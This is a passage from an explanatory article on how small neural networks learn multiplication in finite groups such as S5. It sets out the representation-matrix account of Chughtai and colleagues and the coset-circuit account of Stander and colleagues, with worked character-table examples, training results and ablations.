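# How neural networks learn to multiply in finite groups: irreducible representations, cosets and the dispute between them

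## Group multiplication as a task for a neural network

A finite group is a finite set of elements with a rule for multiplying any two of them. The standard example is the set of all rearrangements of a few objects, where multiplying means carrying out one rearrangement after another. A small neural network can learn such a rule from examples, by learning to predict the product xy of two elements x and y. This task, called group composition, has been a test case since 2023 in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out from a trained network's weights how the network computes its answers.

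Researchers disagree about what these networks do. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network turns each element into a matrix and multiplies the matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on the same groups and concluded that its neurons detect whether the product lies in certain subsets of the group, called cosets. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found structure in the weights that both earlier teams had missed and proposed a description meant to unify the two accounts. All three accounts use groups and their representations, and a group with six elements is enough to illustrate the theory needed to follow the dispute.

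### Groups, subgroups and cosets

In a group, multiplication is associative, an identity element e leaves every element unchanged, and each element x has an inverse x⁻¹ that undoes it. A group is abelian if the order of the factors never matters. For example, the numbers 0 to 112 under addition modulo 113 form the abelian group C₁₁₃. The permutations of n objects form the symmetric group Sₙ, which has n! elements and is non-abelian for n ≥ 3. S₅, with 120 elements, is the main test case in the dispute. Chughtai and colleagues regard symmetric groups as the most fundamental to study because every finite group is isomorphic to a subgroup of some symmetric group (Cayley's theorem).

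S₃ is the group of permutations of the objects 1, 2 and 3. It contains the identity e, three swaps and two rotations. The swaps (12), (13) and (23) each exchange two objects. The rotation (123) sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, and (132) does the reverse. The product xy means "first y, then x", so (12)(23) equals (123), while (23)(12) equals (132).

A subgroup is a subset that is itself a group, which means it contains e and the products and inverses of its elements. In S₃, the permutations that leave object 3 in place form the subgroup H = {e, (12)}. Multiplying every element of H on the left by a fixed group element g gives the left coset gH, and multiplying on the right gives the right coset Hg. H has three left cosets and three right cosets.

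| Left coset of H | What its elements share | Right coset of H | What its elements share |
|---|---|---|---|
| {e, (12)} | 3 goes to 3 | {e, (12)} | 3 goes to 3 |
| {(13), (123)} | 3 goes to 1 | {(13), (132)} | 1 goes to 3 |
| {(23), (132)} | 3 goes to 2 | {(23), (123)} | 2 goes to 3 |

The left cosets of H divide the group into non-overlapping parts of equal size, and so do the right cosets. Knowing a permutation's coset means knowing one fact about it. The left coset determines where object 3 ends up, and the right coset determines which object ends up in place 3.

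Two subgroups H and K are conjugate if K = gHg⁻¹ for some element g of the group. With g = (13), the subgroup {e, (12)} becomes {e, (23)}, which leaves object 1 in place instead of object 3. All three two-element subgroups of S₃ are conjugate. They have the same structure, but each swaps a different pair of objects. A left coset gH is also a right coset of the conjugate subgroup gHg⁻¹, because gH = (gHg⁻¹)g. For example, {(13), (123)}, the set of permutations that send 3 to 1, is a left coset of {e, (12)} and a right coset of {e, (23)}.

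A normal subgroup equals all its conjugates, and its left and right cosets are the same. In S₃, the identity and the two rotations form a normal subgroup, and its other coset consists of the three swaps. When a subgroup is normal, the cosets of x and y determine the coset of xy. For example, a swap times a rotation is always a swap, and the product of two swaps is always the identity or a rotation. The subgroup H lacks this property. Both (13) and (123) send 3 to 1, but (13)(13) = e leaves 3 in place, while (123)(123) = (132) sends it to 2.

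In any Sₙ with n ≥ 2, the permutations built from an even number of swaps form a normal subgroup, the alternating group Aₙ. For n > 4, it is the only normal subgroup besides {e} and the whole group. S₅ therefore offers only one such shortcut, which is to work out whether the product is even or odd. That leaves 60 candidates for the product.

### Representations and characters

A representation ρ assigns to every group element g an invertible matrix ρ(g) such that ρ(xy) = ρ(x)ρ(y), so multiplying group elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. *Combinatorics of asymptotic representation theory* (2012) introduces the subject using S₃ and an equilateral triangle with corners labelled 1, 2 and 3. Every permutation of the labels is a symmetry of the triangle, and each symmetry is a rotation or reflection of the plane, which a 2×2 matrix describes.

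Suppose the triangle's centre is at the origin, with corner 3 on the horizontal axis and corners 1 and 2 at angles of 120° and 240°. The swap (12) is then the reflection with rows (1, 0) and (0, −1), and the swap (23) is the reflection with rows (−½, −√3/2) and (−√3/2, ½). Multiplying the two matrices in this order gives the matrix with rows (−½, −√3/2) and (√3/2, −½). This is the rotation by 120°, which represents (123), so the matrix product agrees with (12)(23) = (123).

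S₃ also has a trivial representation, which assigns the number 1 to every element, and a sign representation, which assigns +1 to even permutations and −1 to odd ones. Another representation uses 3×3 matrices of zeros and ones to permute the three entries of a vector. These matrices all leave the vector (1, 1, 1) unchanged, and they map the plane of vectors whose entries add up to zero into itself. They act on that plane as the symmetries of the triangle, so the three-dimensional representation splits into the trivial representation and the triangle one.

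A representation that does not break up in this way is an irreducible representation, or irrep. Its matrices do not all preserve any subspace other than zero and the whole space. By Maschke's theorem, every representation of a finite group is a combination of irreps. Singh (2010), in *Representation Theory of Finite Groups*, proves this by averaging any projection onto an invariant subspace over the group, which yields a second invariant subspace that completes the first. Over the complex numbers, a finite group has as many irreps as conjugacy classes, the sets of elements that turn into one another under x → gxg⁻¹. The squares of the irreps' dimensions add up to the number of elements in the group. S₃ has three classes (the identity, the swaps and the rotations), and 1² + 1² + 2² = 6, so the trivial, sign and two-dimensional irreps are its only ones.

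A representation is faithful if it assigns a different matrix to each group element. The two-dimensional irrep of S₃ is faithful, but the sign irrep is not, because it assigns −1 to every swap.

The character χ of a representation maps each group element to the trace of its matrix, which is the sum of the diagonal entries. It does not depend on the choice of coordinates, and it is constant on each conjugacy class. For the triangle matrices, the character is 2 at the identity, 1 − 1 = 0 at a reflection, and −½ − ½ = −1 at a rotation by 120°.

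| Irrep of S₃ | Identity (1 element) | Swaps (3 elements) | Rotations (2 elements) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sign | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Two-dimensional | 2 | 0 | −1 |

Singh obtains the last row from the orthogonality of characters, without writing down a matrix. For any two different irreps of this group, the products of their characters sum to zero over the group. If a is the value at the swaps and b is the value at the rotations, then 3a + 2b = −2 and −3a + 2b = −2, so a = 0 and b = −1. All three irreps can be written with real numbers, as *Introduction to representation theory* (2009) notes, and the same holds for every symmetric group. This matters because the weights of these networks are real. For cyclic groups such as C₁₁₃, most of the complex irreps must be combined in pairs to form two-dimensional real ones, which are rotations of the plane.

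The character of a representation of dimension d equals d at the identity and is never larger elsewhere. Some power of ρ(g) is the identity matrix, so the eigenvalues of ρ(g) are roots of unity, and d of them add up to d only if each is 1. In a faithful representation this happens only when g = e, so χ(ab⁻¹) reaches its maximum exactly when a = b. The first account of the networks relies on this test of equality.

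S₅ has seven irreps, one for each way a permutation of five objects can break up into cycles. Their dimensions are 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6, and the squares of these sum to the order of the group: 1 + 1 + 16 + 16 + 25 + 25 + 36 = 120. The one-dimensional irreps are the trivial one and the sign. The standard irrep, of dimension 4, is constructed like the triangle irrep of S₃, by removing the fixed direction (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) from the 5×5 matrices that shuffle the entries of a vector. Its character is the number of objects that a permutation leaves in place, minus one. Multiplying the standard matrices by the sign gives the other four-dimensional irrep, and the two five-dimensional irreps are related in the same way. All five irreps of dimension greater than one are faithful. S₅ has far more subgroups than irreps, 156 in total.

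### Splitting a function into irreps

A function on a group is a list with one number per element, six numbers for S₃ and 120 for S₅. The ordinary Fourier transform splits a signal into frequencies; the group Fourier transform splits any function f on a group into one part per irrep. In the form that Stander and colleagues use, the function is the sum of its parts as follows:

f(g) = (1/|G|) · Σ_ρ d_ρ · tr[ f̂(ρ) ρ(g⁻¹) ], with f̂(ρ) = Σ_a f(a) ρ(a)

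Here |G| is the number of elements in the group, the first sum runs over the irreps ρ, and d_ρ is the dimension of ρ. The coefficient f̂(ρ) is a matrix with d_ρ² entries. The split rewrites the list of |G| numbers without losing any information, so the squares of the dimensions must add up to |G|. For a cyclic group, the irreps are the familiar frequencies. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) points out that in a non-abelian group, a matrix of several coupled coefficients takes the place of a single frequency.

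For example, let f be 1 on the subgroup H = {e, (12)} of S₃ and 0 elsewhere. The transform splits f into parts belonging to different irreps. The trivial part is the average of f, which is ⅓ on all six elements. The sign part is zero because H contains one even and one odd permutation, whose contributions cancel. The two-dimensional irrep supplies the rest, which is ⅔ on H and −⅓ on the other four elements. So apart from a constant, the function that marks membership in H consists of a single irrep. The same is true of every coset of H. Much of the dispute comes from such overlaps, where the same list of weights marks cosets and is also a combination of an irrep's matrix entries.

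### The network

The three teams used almost the same network, described here for S₅, with a single hidden layer. The two inputs x and y each have their own embedding, a table with a learned vector of length 256 for each group element. Chughtai and colleagues kept the left and right tables separate because the groups of interest are non-abelian. The network joins the two inputs' vectors into one of length 512 and passes it through a linear layer to 128 neurons. Each neuron applies the ReLU function, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. A final linear map, the unembedding, turns the 128 results into 120 scores, called logits, one for each group element z. The element with the highest logit is the network's answer.

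Nothing non-linear happens between the embedding tables and the ReLU, so one can merge these steps. For neuron i, the element x on the left contributes a single number w_lⁱ(x), and the element y on the right contributes a single number w_rⁱ(y). Their sum, before the ReLU acts on it, is the neuron's pre-activation. With w_uⁱ(z) for the weight from neuron i to the logit of z, the whole network is

logit(z | x, y) = Σᵢ w_uⁱ(z) · ReLU[ w_lⁱ(x) + w_rⁱ(y) ]

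where i runs from 1 to 128. Wu and colleagues, who write the network in this form, add one learned constant per output, w_b(z). Each neuron thus amounts to three functions on the group, a left one, a right one and an output one. For S₅ that makes 360 numbers per neuron and 46,080 in all, and everything the network does follows from them. Since they are functions on a group, one can apply the group Fourier transform to each of them, or ask whether they are constant on the cosets of some subgroup.

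In this formula, x and y are combined only in the sum inside the ReLU. Without the ReLU, the logit of z would be a number that depends on x and z plus a number that depends on y and z. Such a sum cannot give the right answer the highest logit for every pair, because the logits of the correct answers xy, added up over all pairs, would have the same total as those of the wrong answers xyk, for any fixed k other than e. The network must therefore multiply by adding two numbers and replacing negative results with zero, 128 times, and the accounts differ on how it does so.

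The architecture is the one-layer transformer in which Nanda and colleagues had earlier reverse-engineered addition modulo 113, simplified by removing the attention mechanism. Chughtai and colleagues also trained transformers for comparison. They tried between 32 and 256 hidden neurons and chose 128, more than the task strictly needs, because smaller networks often failed to generalize.

### Training and grokking

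S₅ has 120 × 120 = 14,400 ordered pairs (x, y). Chughtai and colleagues trained the network on a random 40% of them, 5,760 pairs, and tested it on the remaining 8,640. Training ran for 250,000 steps with AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent, using the full training set at each step. The loss falls as the network gives more probability to the correct product. It is near zero when that probability is close to 1, and ln 120, about 4.79, when the network gives all 120 answers equal probability.

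Training also included strong weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step and so favours solutions with small weights. Stander and colleagues used the same settings to train 128 networks on S₅. They also trained 100 networks on S₆. Because S₆ has 720 elements, these networks needed 256 neurons and about 100 hours of computing each, compared with 8 hours for each S₅ network.

Networks trained on this task show grokking, in which they fit the training pairs perfectly early on but only much later, and often suddenly, begin to get the unseen pairs right. Chughtai and colleagues saw this consistently across 50 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. In the network they studied most closely, memorising the training pairs took about 2,000 steps. Over the next 85,000 steps the test loss barely moved, although the weights steadily shrank. The test loss then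 dropped between steps 87,000 and 120,000, while the weights shrank further and more sharply. They attribute this sequence to weight decay, which favours small weights. A general solution needs smaller weights than a memorised table to fit the training pairs equally well, so weight decay eventually removes the table. The measured fall in the weights directly supports this explanation. Their more detailed evidence separates the loss due to the general solution from the loss due to memorisation, but that separation assumes their own account of what the general solution is.

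The definition of grokking doesn't specify how accurate a network must become or how late this must happen. *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (2026), which trains two-layer transformers on S₅ and other groups, counts a network as having memorised once its training accuracy passes 99%, and as having grokked once its accuracy on unseen pairs passes 95%.

The delay depends heavily on whether the network has to find the relevant irreps itself. For twelve groups with up to 720 elements, *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) compared ordinary training with training that restricted the network to the part of the function space belonging to a faithful set of irreps, meaning irreps that together tell all elements of the group apart. On PSL(2,7), a group of 168 elements, ordinary training had not produced grokking after 300,000 steps, while the restricted network grokked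 after 304. This is good evidence that finding the right subspace takes most of the time, but it doesn't show what the neurons compute once their weights lie in that subspace, which is the matter in dispute.

### Why researchers chose this task

Chughtai and colleagues chose group multiplication to test the universality hypothesis rather than for any practical use. The hypothesis is that different networks trained on similar tasks develop similar features and circuits. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents internally, and a circuit is a group of connected features and weights that carries out part of the computation. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability often study one small network in detail, hoping that the findings carry over to larger ones. That hope is reasonable if universality holds, but Chughtai and colleagues argue that if it fails, it would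 be better to put the effort into automated methods that work directly on the models people use.

They distinguish two versions of the hypothesis. Strong universality means that all networks trained in similar ways learn the same features and circuits. Weak universality means that the networks draw on one common family of features and circuits, but which ones a particular network learns is more or less arbitrary.

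Telling strong universality from weak requires many tasks of the same type and, for each task, a list of the solutions a network might find. Finite groups provide both, because each group defines its own multiplication task (addition modulo 113 is one) and mathematicians have already worked out the irreps of the common groups. Researchers can therefore check a trained network against a complete list of candidates. For S₅, which has six non-trivial irreps, strong universality predicts that every network relies on the same ones, while weak universality predicts that each network relies on some of the six, but not necessarily the same ones. Chughtai and colleagues trained networks on seven groups: two cyclic groups, two dihedral groups (the symmetries of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides), S₅, S₆ and A₅. They used four random starting points for each combination of group and architecture,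 except for the hidden-layer network on S₅, where they used 50.

The task also makes an explanation easier to check, because the set of possible inputs is finite and small enough that one can run the network on every pair rather than a sample. Stander and colleagues list this among several advantages over studying real-world models, along with the network's small size and a ready-made basis for analysing its weights, the group Fourier basis.

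## First account: the network multiplies representation matrices

Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the network looks up a matrix for x and a matrix for y, multiplies them, and finds the group element whose matrix matches the result. *Neural Networks Learn Representation Theory*, a workshop version of their paper, describes this as "converting group composition to matrix multiplication". Chughtai and colleagues named the algorithm group composition via representations (GCR), knew of no earlier description of it, and credited Sam Marks with the core idea.

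### The algorithm

GCR works on any finite group with a representation ρ of dimension d. It has three steps:

1. Turn the inputs x and y into the d×d matrices ρ(x) and ρ(y).
2. Multiply the two matrices. Because ρ is a representation, the result is ρ(xy).
3. Give every group element z the score tr(ρ(xy)ρ(z⁻¹)), which equals the character χ(xyz⁻¹). The element with the highest score is the answer.

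Each step has its place in the network. The embedding tables contain the entries of ρ(x) and ρ(y), so the network only has to look them up. The hidden layer multiplies the matrices. The unembedding contains the entries of ρ(z⁻¹) and computes the trace, which is a sum over pairs of entries:

tr(ρ(xy)ρ(z⁻¹)) = Σᵢⱼ ρ(xy)ᵢⱼ · ρ(z⁻¹)ⱼᵢ

For a given z, the numbers ρ(z⁻¹)ⱼᵢ are constants, so the score is a weighted sum of the entries of ρ(xy), which a linear layer can compute exactly. Only the matrix product requires the network to multiply two numbers that both depend on the input. The rest of GCR consists almost entirely of multiplying activations by fixed weights, which networks do all the time. Chughtai and colleagues think this is why GCR suits a neural network, even though it looks needlessly complicated to a person.

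A network can also run GCR with several irreps at once and add up the scores:

logit(z | x, y) = Σ_ρ c_ρ · χ_ρ(xyz⁻¹), with every c_ρ positive

Each irrep then amounts to a separate circuit. S₅ has six non-trivial irreps, so there are six possible circuits, and a network may use any combination that can solve the task. Chughtai and colleagues use the term "key representations" for the irreps that a particular network uses.

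### Why the correct product scores highest

The algorithm works because the character of a d-dimensional real representation satisfies χ(g) ≤ d for every g, with equality only when ρ(g) is the identity matrix.

This follows because some power of ρ(g) is the identity matrix, so ρ(g) is diagonalizable and its d eigenvalues are roots of unity. The eigenvalues add up to at most d, and to exactly d only if each is 1. In that case ρ(g) is the identity matrix, because it is diagonalizable.

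Let g = xyz⁻¹. When z = xy, g is the identity, so the correct answer scores d, the maximum. A wrong answer z gets the same score exactly when ρ(z) = ρ(xy). This never happens if ρ is faithful, but if ρ is the sign irrep of S₅, 60 permutations share the maximum score. When the network adds up the scores from several irreps, a wrong answer ties with the correct one only if it ties in every irrep. No single irrep has to be faithful, as long as the irreps together distinguish all the elements.

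This proves that a network running GCR gives the right answers. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, points out that whether trained networks run GCR is a separate, empirical question.

### A worked example in S₃

For x = (12) and y = (23) in S₃, the network looks up their matrices in the two-dimensional irrep, which represents S₃ as the symmetries of an equilateral triangle. Both matrices are reflections, and the network multiplies them to get the rotation by 120°, with rows (−½, −√3/2) and (√3/2, −½).

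The network then compares this matrix with every candidate z. For z = (123), the matrix ρ(z⁻¹) has rows (−½, √3/2) and (−√3/2, −½), and the trace formula gives ¼ + ¾ + ¾ + ¼ = 2. For z = (12), the matrix ρ(z⁻¹) has rows (1, 0) and (0, −1), and the trace is −½ + ½ = 0. The other scores follow in the same way, or directly from the character table.

| Candidate z | xyz⁻¹ is | Two-dimensional irrep | Sign irrep | Sum |
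|---|---|---|---|---|
| (123) | the identity | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| e | a rotation | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| (132) | a rotation | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| (12), (13) or (23) | a swap | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The two-dimensional irrep is enough to identify (123). The sign irrep can't do this alone, because it assigns 1 to the identity and to both rotations. *Linear representation theory of symmetric group:S3*, a page on the online group theory reference Groupprops, lists these three elements as the sign irrep's kernel. Adding the sign scores still helps, because it widens the gap between the correct answer's score and the next highest from 2 to 3, and a network trained to give the correct answer a probability close to 1 benefits from a larger gap.

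### Addition modulo 113 as a special case

GCR generalizes an algorithm for a single abelian group. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that adds numbers modulo 113. They found that it places the numbers around a circle and adds angles. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The embedding turns x into cos(wx) and sin(wx), and y into cos(wy) and sin(wy). The middle of the network combines them according to the angle-addition formulas:

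cos(w(x+y)) = cos(wx)cos(wy) − sin(wx)sin(wy)

sin(w(x+y)) = sin(wx)cos(wy) + cos(wx)sin(wy)

The output weights then produce cos(w(x+y−z)) for every candidate z. This cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when z = x + y.

In the cyclic group C₁₁₃, the product of x and y is x + y and the inverse of z is −z. Each frequency k corresponds to an irrep that represents x as a rotation by the angle wx, with matrix rows (cos(wx), −sin(wx)) and (sin(wx), cos(wx)). Multiplying the matrices of x and y reproduces the angle-addition formulas entry by entry. The trace of a rotation by an angle θ is 2cos θ, so the GCR score is 2cos(w(x+y−z)), twice the cosine that Nanda and colleagues found. The frequencies k and 113 − k give equivalent irreps, which leaves 56 different ones.

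Since 113 is prime, each of these irreps is faithful, so a single frequency would be enough in theory. But the correct answer would lead by very little, because the highest-scoring wrong answers would score cos(2π/113), or about 99.8% of the maximum. Adding several frequencies helps because their cosines all peak at the correct answer and largely cancel elsewhere. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variance of its logits, and replacing the logits with this sum lowered the test loss from 2.4×10⁻⁷ to 4.7×10⁻⁸. Of the 512 hidden neurons, 433 closely followed a quadratic expression in the sines and cosines of a single frequency.

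Researchers still use GCR as a starting point for other tasks. In *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026) studied transformers that multiply modulo 165. Some numbers, such as 5, have no inverse modulo 165, so the score χ(xyz⁻¹) isn't always defined. But the numbers fall into eight classes according to their greatest common divisor with 165, and each class is a small group with its own identity and inverses. They propose that the network first computes the class of the product and then applies the GCR score within that class. In line with this, a minority of the available frequencies accounted for over 94% of the embedding's variance in every class large enough to analyse.

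### The logits of the main S₅ network

For non-abelian groups, Chughtai and colleagues analysed one network trained on S₅ in detail, largely following the methods that Nanda and colleagues had used for addition. They began with the logits because GCR predicts that these are sums of characters, which can be checked without looking inside the network. S₅ gives 120³ logits, about 1.7 million, one for each combination of x, y and z. For each irrep ρ, they computed the correlation between the logits and the values χ_ρ(xyz⁻¹). It was 0.767 for the standard irrep, 0.509 for the sign irrep and zero for the others.

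The lists for different irreps are orthogonal, so the squared correlations add up to 0.588 + 0.259 = 0.847. Up to rounding, this matches the 84.8% of the logits' variance that Chughtai and colleagues report for the two characters together. Using only this part of the logits reduced the test loss by 70%. The remaining 15%, which GCR doesn't predict, is therefore not helping the network to answer correctly.

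The lists also have equal length, so the correlations show how much weight the network gives each character. The sign character has about two-thirds of the standard character's weight. The character table of S₅, which Durham University's *Character theory* derives, shows why such a mixture is useful.

| xyz⁻¹ is | Number of candidates z | Standard character | Sign character |
|---|---|---|---|
| the identity | 1 | 4 | 1 |
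| one swap | 10 | 2 | −1 |
| two separate swaps | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| a 3-cycle | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| a 3-cycle and a swap | 20 | −1 | −1 |
| a 4-cycle | 30 | 0 | −1 |
| a 5-cycle | 24 | −1 | 1 |

With the standard character alone, the correct answer scores 4, and the next-highest score is 2, shared by the ten permutations that differ from the correct one by a single swap. These all have the opposite parity, so adding the sign character lowers their scores and raises the correct answer's. Adding it at half the weight of the standard character increases the lead from 2 to 3. Any further weight leaves the lead unchanged, because permutations that differ from the correct one by a 3-cycle gain as much as the correct answer does. The network uses a relative weight of about 0.66, slightly more than the half needed to reach the maximum lead.

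### Embeddings, unembedding and neurons

If the embedding tables are lookup tables for matrices, their columns should be combinations of matrix entries. The d² matrix entries of a d-dimensional irrep are functions on the group that span a subspace of dimension d², and the subspaces of different irreps are orthogonal. Chughtai and colleagues merged each embedding table with the linear layer that follows it and measured how much of the result lay in each subspace.

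| Irrep | Left embedding | Right embedding | Unembedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 6.95% | 6.95% | 9.58% |
| Standard | 93.0% | 93.0% | 84.5% |
| Remainder | 0.00% | 0.00% | 5.96% |

The standard irrep contributes 16 dimensions and the sign irrep contributes one, so the embeddings have rank 17 out of a possible 120. In a network with random weights, the standard subspace would account for only about 16/120, or 13%, of each table. All three parts of the network learned the same two irreps at about the same times during training. The sign irrep appeared around step 250 and the standard irrep around step 50,000, well before the test loss dropped. This is strong evidence that the network's inputs and outputs have the form GCR requires.

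The division between irreps extends to individual neurons. Of the 128 hidden neurons, 7 receive only sign components from both inputs, 119 receive only standard components, and 2 never activate. The output weights follow the same division. The sign subspace explains 99.9% of the variance in the weights from the sign neurons to the logits, and the standard subspace explains 93.4% for the standard neurons. The two circuits therefore use separate neurons, which GCR allows but doesn't require.

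### The hidden layer

The central claim is that the hidden layer computes ρ(xy). After the ReLU, each neuron has one activation for each of the 14,400 pairs (x, y). Chughtai and colleagues measured how much of the variance in these activations the entries of ρ(x), ρ(y) and ρ(xy) could explain.

| Explained by | Sign neurons | Standard neurons |
|---|---|---|
| ρ(x) | 33.3% | 39.6% |
| ρ(y) | 33.3% | 37.1% |
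| ρ(xy) | 33.3% | 11.3% |
| None of these | 0.00% | 12.1% |

For the standard neurons, which do most of the computation, ρ(xy) explains only 11.3% of the variance. Most of the variance reflects x or y separately, and another 12% is not explained by x, y or xy. Chughtai and colleagues suspect that this remainder is a by-product of multiplying with a single ReLU layer.

ρ(xy) makes up only a small share of the hidden activations, but that share contains the whole matrix. A change of coordinates within the ρ(xy) part of the hidden layer recovered the standard matrices with a mean squared error below 10⁻⁸ and the sign values exactly. The same method failed for irreps that the network had not learned. The procedure first isolates the part of the activations that has the form of ρ(xy), so a precise match then only requires all 16 entries to be present in some combination. The result shows that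 a linear layer has access to the complete product matrix, but not that the neurons mainly compute it.

They also examined the unembedding weights for this part of the hidden layer. Written in terms of the entries of ρ(xy) and ρ(z⁻¹), these weights form a sparse pattern of nearly equal values. Each entry of one 4×4 matrix is paired with the matching entry of the other, as in the formula for the trace.

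### Ablations

The strongest evidence that the network depends on ρ(xy) comes from ablations, experiments that remove or replace part of a network and measure the effect. For comparison, uniform guessing gives a loss of 4.79.

| Change to the main network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.38×10⁻⁶ |
| Remove the standard ρ(xy) part of the hidden layer | 7.55 |
| Remove the sign ρ(xy) part of the hidden layer | 0.0009 |
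| Remove the parts of the hidden layer other than ρ(xy) | no change |
| Replace the hidden neurons with the exact entries of ρ(xy) | 7.00×10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the 17 GCR directions of the unembedding | 12% lower |
| Keep only the rest of the unembedding | 4.80 |

Removing the standard ρ(xy) part makes the network worse than guessing, even though that part explains only 11.3% of the variance of the standard neurons. Removing the rest of the hidden layer's activity, which is far larger, does not hurt performance. So a component's share of the variance does not reliably indicate its importance here. Removing the sign part raises the loss several hundredfold, but the loss remains very low, as expected if the standard irrep can identify the correct answer alone and the sign irrep only widens that answer's lead over the others.

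Experiments on the logits led to the same conclusion. Removing the sign character raised the loss to 0.0006, removing the standard character raised it to 7.23, and removing both raised it to 7.60.

Chughtai and colleagues applied the same method to earlier stages of training. They define the restricted loss as the loss of a network that keeps only the ρ(xy) part of its hidden layer, for the sign and standard irreps. This loss began to fall before the ordinary test loss did, so the part of the network that GCR describes was already improving while the whole network still failed on unseen pairs. A network restricted to the sign irrep alone could not solve the task.

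Together, these results are good evidence that the ρ(xy) component carries the information the network uses to choose its answer. They don't show how the neurons produce that component, and a different description of the neurons could fit the same ablation results.

### How can a ReLU layer multiply?

The hidden layer can only add its two inputs and replace negative results with zero. The sign irrep is the only one for which Chughtai and colleagues fully worked out how the layer obtains a product from these operations.

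Let s and t be the signs of x and y, each either +1 or −1. Four neurons are enough:

ReLU(s + t) + ReLU(−s − t) − ReLU(s − t) − ReLU(t − s) = 2st

Each neuron activates for exactly one of the four combinations of signs. The active neuron outputs 2, and its output weight is positive when the signs agree and negative when they differ. The sum in the appendix has plus signs throughout, which would make it always equal 2, but the output weights listed there have the correct signs. In the main network, two neurons respond to each of three combinations and one neuron responds to the fourth. That single neuron appears to serve in two copies of the calculation, which is why there are seven sign neurons and not eight.

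This circuit also explains the equal thirds in the hidden-layer measurements. For signs s and t, ReLU(s + t) equals ½(1 + s + t + st), so apart from the constant, each neuron's activation contains s, t and st in equal amounts. The unembedding combines the neurons so that s and t cancel and only st remains, which completes the explanation for this irrep from the weights to the answer.

It works, however, because the inputs can take only two values each. Chughtai and colleagues compare the circuit to an XOR gate, the logical operation that tests whether two bits differ, and note that it can't multiply arbitrary numbers. For the standard irrep, the network would have to multiply two 4×4 matrices. They expect it to do this in a similar way and give a formula for numbers a and b that are each −1, 0 or 1, the only values that occur in most of their matrices:

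ab = ReLU(a + b − 1) + ReLU(−a − b − 1) − ReLU(a − b − 1) − ReLU(−a + b − 1)

The formula is correct, but it is unlikely to describe the main network. It requires a constant of −1 inside each ReLU. The network's hidden layer has no such constant, and its embeddings don't supply one because they contain almost nothing besides the sign and standard components. The formula would also need too many neurons. Multiplying two 4×4 matrices the usual way takes 64 multiplications, or 256 neurons at four each, whereas the network has 119 standard neurons. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that networks use a more efficient method such as Strassen's algorithm, but that would still take 49 multiplications, or 196 neurons. A method with fewer multiplications may exist, especially since the product only has to be approximate, but they don't identify one.

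An activation function that squares its input would remove the difficulty, because ab = ¼((a + b)² − (a − b)²) for any two numbers a and b. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* uses this activation in its proofs about training, but the networks in the dispute use ReLU.

The same gap affects their explanation of the logits that GCR doesn't predict. They argue that the hidden layer also contains large ρ(x) and ρ(y) terms, because ReLUs can only approximate a matrix product. The unembedding can't separate these terms completely from ρ(xy), so some of them leak into the logits. This is plausible, but they don't calculate how large the leak should be. The main network also happened to fit well. In three other S₅ networks, the characters explained only 39% to 60% of the variance of the logits.

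Earlier work on addition had left the same step unexplained. According to *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Nanda and colleagues clearly described every part of their transformer except the ReLU layer, which they treated as a black box. They showed that its output contained sines and cosines of x + y, but not how the neurons computed them.

Chughtai and colleagues also found a pattern that is not part of GCR. They plotted the embeddings of S₅ in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that places similar vectors close together. The permutations formed clusters, and each cluster was a coset of a subgroup with 12 elements. In other training runs, the clusters were cosets of other subgroups. Because t-SNE is partly random, they found it hard to tell whether the clusters were meaningful.

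## Second account: the network tests which coset the product lies in

Chughtai and colleagues had seen cosets in their plots of the embeddings, but couldn't tell whether these clusters meant anything. Stander and colleagues concluded that cosets are the mechanism itself. In their account, a typical neuron tests whether the product xy lies in one particular coset, and the network finds xy by ruling out everything else. They call this the coset circuit. It has three steps:

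1. The embedding tables record which cosets x and y belong to, for dozens of left and right cosets.
2. Each hidden neuron combines one fact about x with one fact about y. Together, these two facts determine whether xy lies in a particular coset.
3. The unembedding lowers the logits of all elements in the cosets that the hidden layer has ruled out. With enough tests, xy is the only element that none of them excludes.

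The second step only requires the network to add two numbers and set negative results to zero, which is all a ReLU layer can do. The coset circuit therefore offers an explanation for the step that the first account left open.

### The sign neuron

The simplest tests use the alternating group A₅, whose two cosets are the even and the odd permutations. A₅ is normal, so the cosets of x and y determine the coset of xy. In the neuron that Stander and colleagues describe, the left input is +1 for an even x and −1 for an odd x. The right input is −1 for an even y and +1 for an odd y.

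| x | y | Sum of inputs | After the ReLU | Product xy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| even | even | 0 | 0 | even |
| odd | odd | 0 | 0 | even |
| even | odd | 2 | 2 | odd |
| odd | even | −2 | 0 | odd |

(The paper's list of cases swaps the last two rows, but its formula and its diagram of the neuron agree with the table.)

If the neuron activates, the product is odd. If it outputs 0, the product is even in two of the three remaining cases and odd in the third, where the ReLU turns −2 into 0. A second neuron with both signs reversed activates only in this third case, so both neurons output 0 only when the product is even. Every network that Stander and colleagues trained had at least two sign neurons.

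The two accounts hardly differ on the sign neurons. Chughtai and colleagues explained these neurons as multiplying two numbers that are each +1 or −1, and finding that product is the same as finding which coset of A₅ contains xy.

### A neuron that tests where one object goes

The sign only narrows the product down to 60 candidates. Every other test in S₅ must use a subgroup that isn't normal, so the left cosets of x and y do not determine the left coset of xy. Stander and colleagues found that the networks avoid this problem by using the right coset of x for one subgroup and the left coset of y for a conjugate subgroup.

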